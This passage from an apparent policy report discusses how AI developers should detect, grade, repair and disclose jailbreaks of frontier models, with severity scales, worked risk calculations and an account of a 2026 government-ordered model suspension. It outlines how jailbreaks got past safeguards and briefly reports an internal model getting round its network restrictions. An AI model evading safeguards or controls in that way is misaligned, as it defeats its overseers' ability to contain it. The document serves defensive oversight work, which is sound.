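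In the same post, OpenAI claimed over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It gave no breakdown, so it is unclear whether any of the cases involved biology. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) noted the lack of a baseline. The number could reflect more danger, a lower threshold for referral or better detection. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

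Police who already have a suspect can also ask OpenAI for the suspect's conversations, if the company still has them. In its rules for government requests, OpenAI (2026) commits to disclosing user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury.

### What to check and how often

A developer should decide in advance what change in each indicator will make it act, or it may explain away every bad week. False alarms also have to be rare enough that staff take the trigger seriously. Suppose later review finds an average of four unrelated conversations a week that the live filter should have blocked. Chance alone will produce eight or more in about one week in 20, or two to three times a year. It will produce ten or more only about four times in ten years, so ten is a better trigger.

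The intervals and triggers in the table are suggested starting points, not any company's rules. Acting on either means opening an investigation and, if there is a new jailbreak, grading how serious it is.

| Indicator | How often to check | Change that should trigger action |
|---|---|---|
| Test requests that the filters should block, on every route to the model | Hourly | Any request gets an answer |
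| Classifier blocks, by route and type of customer | Daily | The number halves or doubles with no known cause |
| Dangerous answers that only later review caught | Daily | The weekly count passes a limit that chance would rarely exceed, or unrelated accounts share a wording |
| Public forums and social media | Daily | A posted jailbreak works on the biology test questions |
| Red-team and bounty reports | On arrival, with trends monthly | One jailbreak answers most of the test set, or the typical time to find one halves |
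| Illicit markets | Weekly | Someone offers a working jailbreak or access to a vetted customer's account |
| Flagged users waiting for human review | Daily | A high-priority case has waited more than a day |
| Tips from other companies and authorities | On arrival | A tip matches an existing account |
| New accounts linked to banned biology users | Weekly | A banned user has regained access |
| Biology use of older, less guarded models | Monthly | Users move there after blocks on a stronger model |
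| Disguised test projects | Monthly | The system finds fewer than the risk estimate assumes |
| Biology traffic without stored records | Monthly | Its share grows, or blocks become more common there than elsewhere |

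## Grading and repairing a newly found jailbreak

A report of a new jailbreak may contain only one successful conversation. Within hours, the developer has to work out whether the jailbreak is universal and could support months of biological work, or is narrow and happened to produce one answer.

### The first hours

Staff begin by running the reported prompts many times in the live product, because a prompt that fails once may work on the tenth attempt. They must also find out which model answered. SecurityWeek reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 routes sensitive biology and cybersecurity requests to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. A user may therefore think he has bypassed Fable 5's safeguards when the answer came from Opus 4.8.

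A jailbreak may work on one platform and fail on another. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts to its own service and to Amazon's and Google's clouds to check that its classifiers block the same content everywhere. Testing a reported jailbreak on every platform would show whether it defeats the classifiers or only works where they are not running.

Next, the developer tries the jailbreak on other dangerous questions. Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty programme try to get answers to eight. If those eight are a random sample of the subject, a jailbreak that gets answers to all of them could still have a true success rate as low as 69%. If it got answers to all 60 questions in a random sample of that size, the rate would probably be at least 95%. A developer therefore needs more questions than a bounty programme uses to establish whether a jailbreak is universal.

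Specialists then compare the answers with those of the unguarded model, ideally without knowing which are which. Many jailbreaks make answers worse, but a developer can't assume that a new one does. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* describes universal jailbreaks that AISI found in cybersecurity tests before OpenAI released GPT-5.6. According to its account of OpenAI's system card, the jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's scores on public hacking tests.

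Meanwhile, other staff search the logs for earlier use of the jailbreak. They need to look for variations as well as the exact wording, because people often alter a jailbreak before passing it on. If they find someone who has used it for two months, the developer has to investigate what that person has already learned.

Whoever has the authority to restrict the model should hear about the report immediately, before grading is finished. If the jailbreak might work on other developers' models, those developers need to know too. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for the US government. They would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test them on models across the industry, assess the severity, share the findings within government and decide what to publish.

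A jailbreak's first grade may become outdated as people improve the jailbreak. CNAS notes that AISI took hours to develop a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5, and days to extend it to long tasks in which the model acts on its own. Developers should therefore regrade a jailbreak after their own specialists have spent a few days trying to improve it.

### Anthropic's severity scale

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic listed four things that determine how and how quickly it responds to a jailbreak: whether the jailbreak is public, how universal it is and how well it preserves the model's abilities, what a repair would take, and how the repair would affect legitimate users. Only the first two concern danger, so a company that weighs all four together might play down a dangerous jailbreak because the repair would be difficult or would hurt legitimate users.

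A severity scale establishes how dangerous a jailbreak is before anyone discusses the downsides of fixing it. Anthropic proposed one for cyber attacks in July 2026, shortly after it restored access to Fable 5, so that developers and governments could describe jailbreaks in the same terms. Its levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

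Four scores determine the level:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. It scores highest if the answers match an expert's work or greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or kinds of attack the jailbreak works on. A jailbreak that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
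- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the jailbreak. A public one gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is at level 0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise the developer adds the four scores and converts the sum into a level. Reviewers can raise this level, for example because a single answer is dangerous enough to need a response, no repair is possible soon, or the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with another known weakness. They can never lower it, which prevents a company from dismissing an inconvenient result after calculating it, although the company still chooses the four scores.

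Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have scored well above zero. Finding the same flaw today would put the jailbreak at level 0, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, so the attacker gains nothing from the model's help.

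Other scales use different criteria. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* presents an earlier system that scores jailbreaks on severity, flexibility and real-world impact. CNAS would judge how universal a jailbreak is, how dangerous the content it unlocks is, how many people can obtain or reproduce it, and its "depth", which is greater if the jailbreak lasts through a conversation or a long task instead of a single exchange. Depth matters especially for a long biological project.

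Anthropic called its July version of the scale an early draft and asked for criticism, so anyone who uses the scale should check for a later version and record which version they used for each grade.

### Adapting the scale to biology

A developer could keep the four scores for biology, but would have to change what they measure. The table gives one possible version.

| Score | What it could measure in biology |
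|---|---|
| Capability gain | The gain for novices and for trained biologists, scored separately, with the higher score counting |
| Breadth | The share of the stages of a weapons project on which the jailbreak helps |
| Ease of weaponization | How reliably an unskilled user can keep the jailbreak working through weeks of follow-up questions |
| Discoverability | How many people could obtain the jailbreak, used to decide how urgent the repair is |

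The cyber version gives less weight to help that only novices would find useful. That would be a mistake in biology, where developers built many of their safeguards to stop novices. Wrong answers also matter more in biology, because someone growing cells may lose two weeks to a bad instruction, while a hacker can often test code in seconds. Specialists should therefore check whether a jailbroken model's answers are correct, and give a lower score to a jailbreak that produces convincing mistakes.

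Adding the scores can also hide a jailbreak that is extremely dangerous in one person's hands, because a low discoverability score lowers the total. In this invented example, each score runs from 0 to 4.

| | Public jailbreak with poor answers | Secret jailbreak with excellent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 4 |
| Breadth | 4 | 4 |
| Ease of weaponization | 4 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 4 | 0 |
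| Sum | 13 | 10 |
| Attackers who use it | 10 | 1 |
| Added chance of success for each | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| Added expected successes | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The public jailbreak has the higher sum, but the secret one adds twice as much risk. Reviewers could correct this by raising the secret jailbreak's level. For biology, a fixed rule would be safer, under which any jailbreak with the top score for capability gain is at least at level 3, however few people know about it. Another reason for the rule is that an epidemic can't be undone, whereas a company can often restore its computers after an attack.

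The Log4Shell rule also needs care when applied to jailbreaks. Scanners that detect the Log4Shell flaw help defenders fix it, so the public is safer than in 2021. But if a second AI model starts giving the same dangerous biological help as a jailbroken one, the jailbreak's capability gain falls even though no vaccine or other defence has appeared. A developer should record both the gain over other tools and the absolute danger of the answers, so that nobody mistakes a falling grade for falling danger.

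Anthropic was able to publish its Log4Shell example because the flaw is old and widely known. A useful biological example would have to state what the attacker asked and why the answer helped, and that information is itself dangerous. Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement. A developer could publish the scores with a general explanation and harmless substitute questions, and let a body such as AISI check the real cases.

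### How repairs work

Developers usually make a lasting repair by retraining the classifier. Staff collect the jailbreak prompts that worked, use an AI system to write many variations, and label them all as dangerous. They also add harmless requests that look similar, because otherwise the classifier may learn to block anything in that style. They then test the retrained classifier on variations they left out of training. A developer can also build a new classifier, as Anthropic did to end the suspension of Fable 5.

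A quicker repair is to block more requests. A classifier typically scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking begins. Lowering that threshold catches more disguised attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic calls these blocked harmless requests a "safety margin", and made the margin in its cyber classifiers larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

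How many more harmless conversations a stricter classifier blocks depends on how much traffic it handles. If people have ten million harmless biology conversations a month, blocking 1.5% of them instead of 1% stops another 50,000. That may be worthwhile for a few days while staff retrain the classifier, but would be hard to justify permanently for a narrow jailbreak. Passing blocked requests to a weaker model reduces the disruption, since a student with an ordinary question still gets an answer.

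Banning the accounts that used the jailbreak takes effect immediately and inconveniences almost nobody else if the developer can tell attackers from testers. But the jailbreak still works for everyone who has not yet used it, so bans can only limit misuse while the developer makes the other repairs.

### How well quick repairs hold

Quick repairs seem to stop close variants of known jailbreaks fairly well, but there is much less evidence about whether they stop attackers who adapt. Anthropic's retraining test on older and newer red-team prompts supports the first point but does not address the second.

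0DIN's *one jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* counted working jailbreaks in three Claude models. The total fell from 130 for Opus 4.7 to 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The figure for Fable 5 is a minimum, because testing ended early when the model was suspended. The counts compare whole models, so they show that developers can improve their defences over time, but not how much any one quick repair contributed.

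AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 are less reassuring. Penligent reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them. This is consistent with repairs blocking particular attacks and leaving others open, but we can't measure how well the repairs generalised without knowing which ones were in place in each round.

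Developers use automated attackers to find weaknesses, then train new models to resist those attacks and similar ones. In *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, independent researcher Jasmine Cui objects that this approach amounts to giving a model a list of forbidden things, and that no list is exhaustive. She is right that this training can't guarantee a model will resist every jailbreak, but a repair can still be worthwhile if it makes the next jailbreak take much longer to find.

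A test that finds no working jailbreaks after a repair leaves the same doubt as a similar result before release. If 200 variants of the jailbreak all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1.5%. A better test is to tell skilled red teamers what the developer changed and measure how long they take to get around it. The developer should report that time along with the change in how many harmless requests are blocked, because a classifier that blocks everything would also pass the test.

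### Telling others about a jailbreak

The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and each company can repair only its own. An outside body can warn every affected company and follow up if one ignores the report. One precedent is *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) from the CERT Coordination Center, which is based at Carnegie Mellon University and coordinates reports of software flaws.

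A recent complaint shows why a developer might need to follow up on jailbreak reports. Kuszmar (2026), in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, described jailbreaks that worked on nearly all major language models. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), two of the seven he found worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked his reports as resolved. He says he retried one a few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, that the same prompts still worked, and that Anthropic did not answer his messages. This is his account alone, and the dangerous answers iGuRu.gr lists did not concern biology. But a developer can easily guard against such a failure by adding every repaired jailbreak to a permanent set of tests and running them after each product change.

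Software companies usually get a fixed time to repair a flaw before the finder publishes it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic will shorten this period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws that Claude finds in other companies' software, starting with those it reports in January 2027. Anthropic says it is making the change because another AI model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. The policy does not generally apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic.

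The same reasoning suggests that keeping a jailbreak secret protects the public for less time than it used to. But publishing the wording of a biological jailbreak could do lasting harm, because it might work on open-weight models that nobody can repair. After a deadline, a coordinator could instead publish that the jailbreak exists, how severe it is and which companies have repaired it, and give the wording only to developers and government testers. Companies would still be under pressure to act, and attackers would learn little.

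### When someone claims a jailbreak cannot be repaired

In July 2026 a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a jailbreak that developers could not repair, and withheld the method from both developers and the public. SecurityWeek reported that he had also claimed in June to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic disputed. Withholding the new method from the public is sensible if the claim is true, but developers need to see it to repair the weakness or show that he is wrong.

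Jailbreaks can be called "unrepairable" because developers can't eliminate all of them. CNAS points out that every classifier learns an approximate boundary between safe and dangerous requests, so some attack will always get through. Developers can still repair each jailbreak they know about. "Unrepairable" can also make a stronger claim, that a particular jailbreak will survive every attempt to stop it.

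A jailbreak could survive in this way if it depends on something legitimate users need. Willison (2026) quotes the cybersecurity expert Katie Moussouris on prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards in June. She argued that they worked because they were ordinary requests to fix and test software, and that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defensive work. The biological equivalent would be a request that a vaccine developer might make in the same words. The model's developer could still stop the public from using such a jailbreak by allowing that whole kind of work only for vetted scientists. The jailbreak would therefore be unrepairable only if the developer were unwilling to impose that restriction.

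An independent tester could check much of Pliny's claim without publishing anything. The tester would write new questions, have Pliny get answers from the guarded model, and compare those answers with the unguarded model's. This would test whether the jailbreak exists, how widely it works and how good its answers are. The developer would have to confirm that its model produced the answers, and could then read Pliny's prompts in its logs. A claimant therefore can't give a fully convincing demonstration on a company's own service without exposing the method to that company, unless the company keeps no record of the conversation.

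One demonstration would not show that the jailbreak is permanent. To show that, the claimant would have to succeed again on new questions after the developer attempted a repair, preferably several times. A record of finding jailbreaks makes it more likely that Pliny has found another, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody can fix it.

Until then, the developer has to act on a probability. In the earlier worked example, the guarded model adds 0.00414 expected successes a year, and a lasting universal jailbreak that every attacker could find in 50 hours would raise this to 0.01044. If the limit is 0.005, expected successes exceed it once the developer puts the chance of this outcome above about 14%. For the outcome to occur, the claim must be true and attackers must also find the jailbreak, so its chance may be much lower than the chance that Pliny has something. The developer can cheaply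 reduce its uncertainty by offering him a reward for a private test, searching its logs for his prompts and asking its own red team to look for the same weakness.

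## Choosing between a repair, restricted access and withdrawal

A repair can take from a day to several months, and meanwhile the developer has to decide what people can still do with the model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, set out the choices, drawing on how security teams respond to computer break-ins. A developer can limit who uses a model, how often they use it, which features it has and what they may use it for, or shut the model down. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), stresses that the developer also needs to set thresholds for these steps and monitor the model continuously.

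### The options from mildest to strongest

The times in the table are rough estimates for a developer that keeps the model on its own servers.

| Option | Time to take effect | Effect on attackers | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the safeguards while the model keeps running | Days for many jailbreaks, months for a fundamental weakness | None until the repair is ready | Almost none |
| Block more requests | Hours | Stops some disguised requests | More harmless questions go unanswered |
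| Send risky topics to a weaker model | Hours, if the routing already exists | Makes the help they get worse | Researchers get worse answers |
| Answer risky topics only for verified users | Weeks to set up, hours to switch on | Shuts out most strangers | Scientists have to apply, and some will not qualify |
| Remove tools or features | Hours to days | Slows long or automated projects | Some customers' products stop working |
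| Suspend the model | Minutes to hours | Ends all help from this model | Everyone loses the model for a time |
| Retire the model permanently | Minutes to hours | Also prevents a repeat | Everyone has to move to another model |

O'Brien and colleagues also list limits on how many prompts a user can send in a given period. A cap of five biology questions a day would hardly bother most students, but the novices in Hong's laboratory trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day. The cap would also stop an attacker from asking 30 saved-up questions on the first day of a lapse. It would be much less effective against someone with several accounts and would not stop someone who needs only three answers.

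A developer can remove features by reducing how much text the model takes into account at once, restarting conversations after a few exchanges, or cutting off the model's access to other software. Restarts could defeat a jailbreak that depends on a long conversation, although Cisco's researchers needed only five turns for theirs. The developer can also try to train the dangerous ability out of the model, but O'Brien and colleagues note that a common training method only steers a model away from dangerous answers and leaves the ability in place.

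A developer that suspends a model may have to shut out even its trusted customers. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which attackers use a leaked model to get past the filters of a more capable one, faster than its developer can repair them. The developer makes no exception for trusted customers, because the attackers could break into their accounts. Going back to an older version may not help, since the same jailbreak might work on it, so a developer sometimes has to withdraw several versions at once.

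### How Anthropic restricted biology on Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 is an example of restricting access by topic over several months. Anthropic launched it in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. It passed blocked questions to an older model, at first Claude Opus 4.8 and later Claude Opus 5, a process it calls fallback. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give an attacker help unavailable elsewhere. The company said that without the broad filter, it would have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

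Many of the questions that triggered fallbacks were harmless. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reported that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower filter. Before retraining the classifier, it had consulted internal and external experts and rewritten the rules the classifier learns from to describe harmless uses in detail. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now mostly reached Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so biologists and drug developers could not use Fable 5 for professional research.

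The 85% figure measures how much the change helped users. Anthropic said only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, so an outsider cannot tell whether the change also increased the number of dangerous requests that get through.

Even with better rules, the AI developer will sometimes need to know who a user is to distinguish medical research from a poisoner's work. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

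Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to some Claude models with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes work with the US government on a programme that would let life scientists use Mythos-class models, and says the first participants have enrolled. The announcement also offers 10,000 scientists free or discounted subscriptions, but for now limits those in biology and chemistry to Opus-class models, so most biologists do not yet have access to the best model.

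Broad filters can also obstruct urgent work. In the hantavirus case, which Constantin also reported, Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control. The model may not have been Fable 5, but a health agency investigating any outbreak asks the kind of questions such a filter is meant to block. A developer can reduce this problem by verifying such agencies before it restricts anything. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, the developer verifies customers such as emergency services in advance, and they keep full access when everyone else's is cut.

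### A decision rule

In the worked example, the model with working safeguards adds 0.00414 expected successful attacks a year. If the safeguards fail completely and nobody repairs them, this rises to 0.01104. A developer with a limit of 0.008 then has to act. Each month of delay adds about 0.0006 expected successful attacks compared with working safeguards. If a successful attack kills 100,000 people, that is nearly 60 expected deaths a month.

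The developer cannot work out from the limit alone how fast to act. If the limit applies to total uplift over a year, the safeguards could stay broken for about 204 days before the total passed 0.008. A developer that waited that long would keep to its limit but accept about 390 more expected deaths than if the safeguards had worked throughout. A partial failure might never reach the limit. If only half the attackers had access to the jailbreak, yearly uplift would be 0.00759.

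Clymer and colleagues would have the developer act before the estimate passes the limit, but a fuller rule also has to weigh what users would lose:

1. Estimate the yearly uplift under each option, as if that option stayed in force all year.
2. Rule out every option that leaves uplift above the limit, except for the time it takes to switch to another.
3. Choose the remaining option with the lowest total of expected harm and lost benefits.
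4. Set a date by which the repair must pass its tests. If it fails, make the choice again with new estimates.

To apply the rule, the developer has to measure harms and benefits in the same unit. Suppose the model does as much good each month as saving 400 lives, and sending all biology questions to a weaker model would lose a tenth of that benefit. Suppose also that blocking more requests would restore half of the protection the safeguards used to provide. The weaker model would remove 90% of the uplift, and verified access would remove 85%, since a few attackers would pass the checks. All these inputs are invented, and the table counts deaths relative to a world without the model.

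| Option | Yearly uplift | Expected deaths a month | Benefits lost a month, in lives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model running during the repair | 0.01104 | 92 | 0 | 92 |
| Block more requests | 0.00759 | 63 | 10 | 73 |
| Send biology to a weaker model | 0.00110 | 9 | 40 | 49 |
| Answer biology only for verified users | 0.00166 | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| Suspend the model | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

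Verified access has the lowest total. A developer that has not yet set it up should send biology requests to the weaker model now and restore access for verified scientists later, which is roughly the order Anthropic followed. Suspending the model loses more than four times what it saves, because most of the model's benefits in this example are unrelated to biology.

Sending biology requests to the weaker model becomes worthwhile once the chance that the safeguards have failed completely passes about 17%. It does slightly more harm than good if the safeguards still work, with a total of 43 against 35 for leaving the model alone, but much more good than harm if they have failed completely.

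### How the answer depends on uncertain inputs

The best option changes with the number of deaths the developer expects from a successful attack:

| Deaths per successful attack | Option with the lowest total | Total a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Keep the model running during the repair | 9 |
| 100,000 | Answer biology only for verified users | 44 |
| 1 million | Send biology to a weaker model | 132 |
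| 5 million | Suspend the model | 400 |

In the first row, the limit still rules out keeping the model running, because it applies to the number of successful attacks, not the number of deaths. The developer might reasonably decide that the limit is too strict for smaller attacks, but it should change the limit before an incident, when it has nothing to gain from doing so.

The expected harm that justifies suspending the model is about a hundred times the expected harm that justifies some restriction. A hundredfold error in the number of attacks would therefore matter as much as a hundredfold error in the number of deaths. The middle half of the forecasts in Parry and colleagues' survey of epidemic risk spanned a 200-fold range, so reasonable experts could disagree about whether to leave this model unrestricted or take it offline.

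The effect of a restriction is also uncertain. A jailbreak that disguises dangerous biology as something else may get past the classifier that decides which questions go to the weaker model. If sending biology questions to the weaker model removed only half the uplift, the total for this option in the 100,000-death example would rise from 49 to 86, which is worse than blocking more requests. The developer should test the new restriction against the jailbreak before relying on it.

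If attackers would respond to a restriction by switching to another company's model, many scientists could switch too, so the restriction would prevent few attacks but the public would also lose little. A developer that considers only the attackers' alternatives will restrict access too rarely. It should also not count its own lost sales as lost benefits, because a customer who moves to an equally good rival loses almost nothing.

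### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic's policy and the main text of OpenAI's contain no rule for when to withdraw a released model whose safeguards have failed.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. In it, the company promises to keep its protections against known biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, and to report noteworthy lapses, generally in its next Risk Report, which comes out every three to six months. Anthropic also says it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. Its firmer commitments to delay deployment depend on what competitors are doing and cover only models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, so a failed biology classifier would not trigger them on its own.

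Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) were stricter than the February 2026 rewrite. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. A later version had a section called "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", which the rewrite does not have.

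*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the policy's rewrite, predicts that the move away from "hard commitments" will upset some people. It adds that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. That is true, but a written rule still constrains the company somewhat, because the company has to abandon it in public.

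Anthropic's main reason for the change is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. This is a serious argument against a long pause, but a much weaker one against promising to send biology questions to an older model for two weeks, which would not affect the company's other work.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers failed safeguards in one sentence. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the information and "review the sufficiency" of the safeguards. The framework's main text sets no deadline for this review and does not specify any result that would require OpenAI to withdraw the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend stronger safeguards, but the company's leaders decide, and the group tries to keep its recommendations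 "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The framework is much firmer about what happens before release. OpenAI may not release a model rated High without sufficient safeguards, and it must halt further development of a model rated Critical until it has specified safeguards that would be sufficient. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before each move from research to internal use and then to the public. OpenAI says it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI uses these reviews to decide whether a model can advance to the next stage, but when a jailbreak is found after release, it has to decide whether to restrict or withdraw a model that is already in use.

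OpenAI may fill this gap. The Free Press Journal reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework, announced in May, covers incident response as part of the company's legal duties in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

A useful commitment would name a measurable trigger, a deadline and the restriction that follows. For example, a developer could promise to send all biology questions to a weaker model if a jailbreak gets the original model to answer most of the developer's private biology test questions and no repair passes testing within three days. If the jailbreak gets past that restriction too, the developer would suspend the model. The commitment should also state what evidence the developer needs before lifting the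 restriction. Otherwise, customer complaints may lead the developer to lift it too soon.

### How the decision goes wrong

The most dangerous mistake is to wait for proof that someone has used the jailbreak to cause harm. A biological project may show no public sign until people fall ill, and withdrawing the model then is too late to help them. OpenAI is right to check a report before drawing conclusions, but a developer can restrict access to biology while it checks. In the example with 100,000 deaths per attack, a week of unnecessary restriction loses benefits worth about nine lives and prevents about seven expected deaths, a net loss of two lives. If the safeguards have failed, waiting a week before restricting access loses about ten.

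O'Brien and colleagues suggest making some restrictions automatic, either because a failure could spread before staff can meet or to hold a company to its own thresholds. Staff still need the power to act when the automatic system misses something. The trigger must also be hard to set off by accident, because a developer will soon switch it off if false alarms restrict biology-related use every week.

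Commercial pressure, however, discourages withdrawal. Shutting down a model can damage a company's reputation and finances, expose it to lawsuits and send its customers to a less careful rival. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many products could depend on them. A company would find it much harder to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks had built into their software a year earlier. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that tell customers in advance that the developer may restrict the model, and suggest that companies that restrict their models may need support from regulators or industry standards.

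A developer could let the head of its safeguards team order a restriction lasting a few days, and require senior approval to lift it early. Anthropic's approval process for deployment is a sensible check, but it is too slow for the first day of an incident. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the company's risk assessments and the deployment plans based on them. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report too.

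A shutdown that nobody has rehearsed may fail in easily preventable ways. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop its research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research project does not need its own off switch. After an internal model got round its network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

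Stopping a released model is harder, because it may also run on other companies' clouds and inside customers' products. A drill should test whether the restriction takes effect on every route to the model and whether customers' software switches to the fallback without crashing. The developer should also practise returning to normal service, including running the tests that the repaired safeguards have to pass.

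Finally, users may respond to a restriction by switching to a less guarded model, as the bird flu scientist did when Anthropic's classifiers blocked the work. A developer that restricts its newest model therefore has to test which questions its older models will answer. Sending questions to a weaker model at least keeps users where the developer can monitor them. The developer should warn other companies before it announces either step, because attackers are likely to try those companies' models next.

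## Government powers to withdraw a model and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

A developer can rewrite its own commitments, so a government worried about a jailbreak may want to restrict a model without the developer's consent. The US government first did this in June 2026, when its export controls led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks. The jailbreak concerned software vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers can use to break into computers), not biology. But the dispute was about how serious the jailbreak was and who should decide, and a biological jailbreak would raise the same questions.

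### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations for defensive security work. The company had said models of this class were too good at hacking for general release, so it was relying on the safeguards to make Fable 5 safe to release.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what followed. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary. On 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or remove the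 model.

Accounts differ on how much time Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline without warning. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which retells a Politico report, describes about 24 hours of attempts to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

The order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had cut off everyone's access by 10 pm.

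On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, but not Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, which makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than filters. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

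### What is known of the evidence

Most public information about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the security expert who defended the bypassing prompts as ordinary repair work. She says Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison quotes, but the company chose her to see the report, and she signed an open letter supporting its position.

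Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but gave them much of what they wanted in another form. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail Anthropic had not mentioned in its statement of 12 June. Every model Anthropic tested could also write such code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

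If these results are right, the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. The results are weaker evidence about what else the technique could have produced, because flaws that Haiku 4.5 can exploit don't show whether the technique would also have unlocked Fable 5's rarer abilities. To find out, a tester would have to use the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in the report.

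### The dispute over the order

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly made the government's case. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Another, quoted by Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the company's response to the problem.

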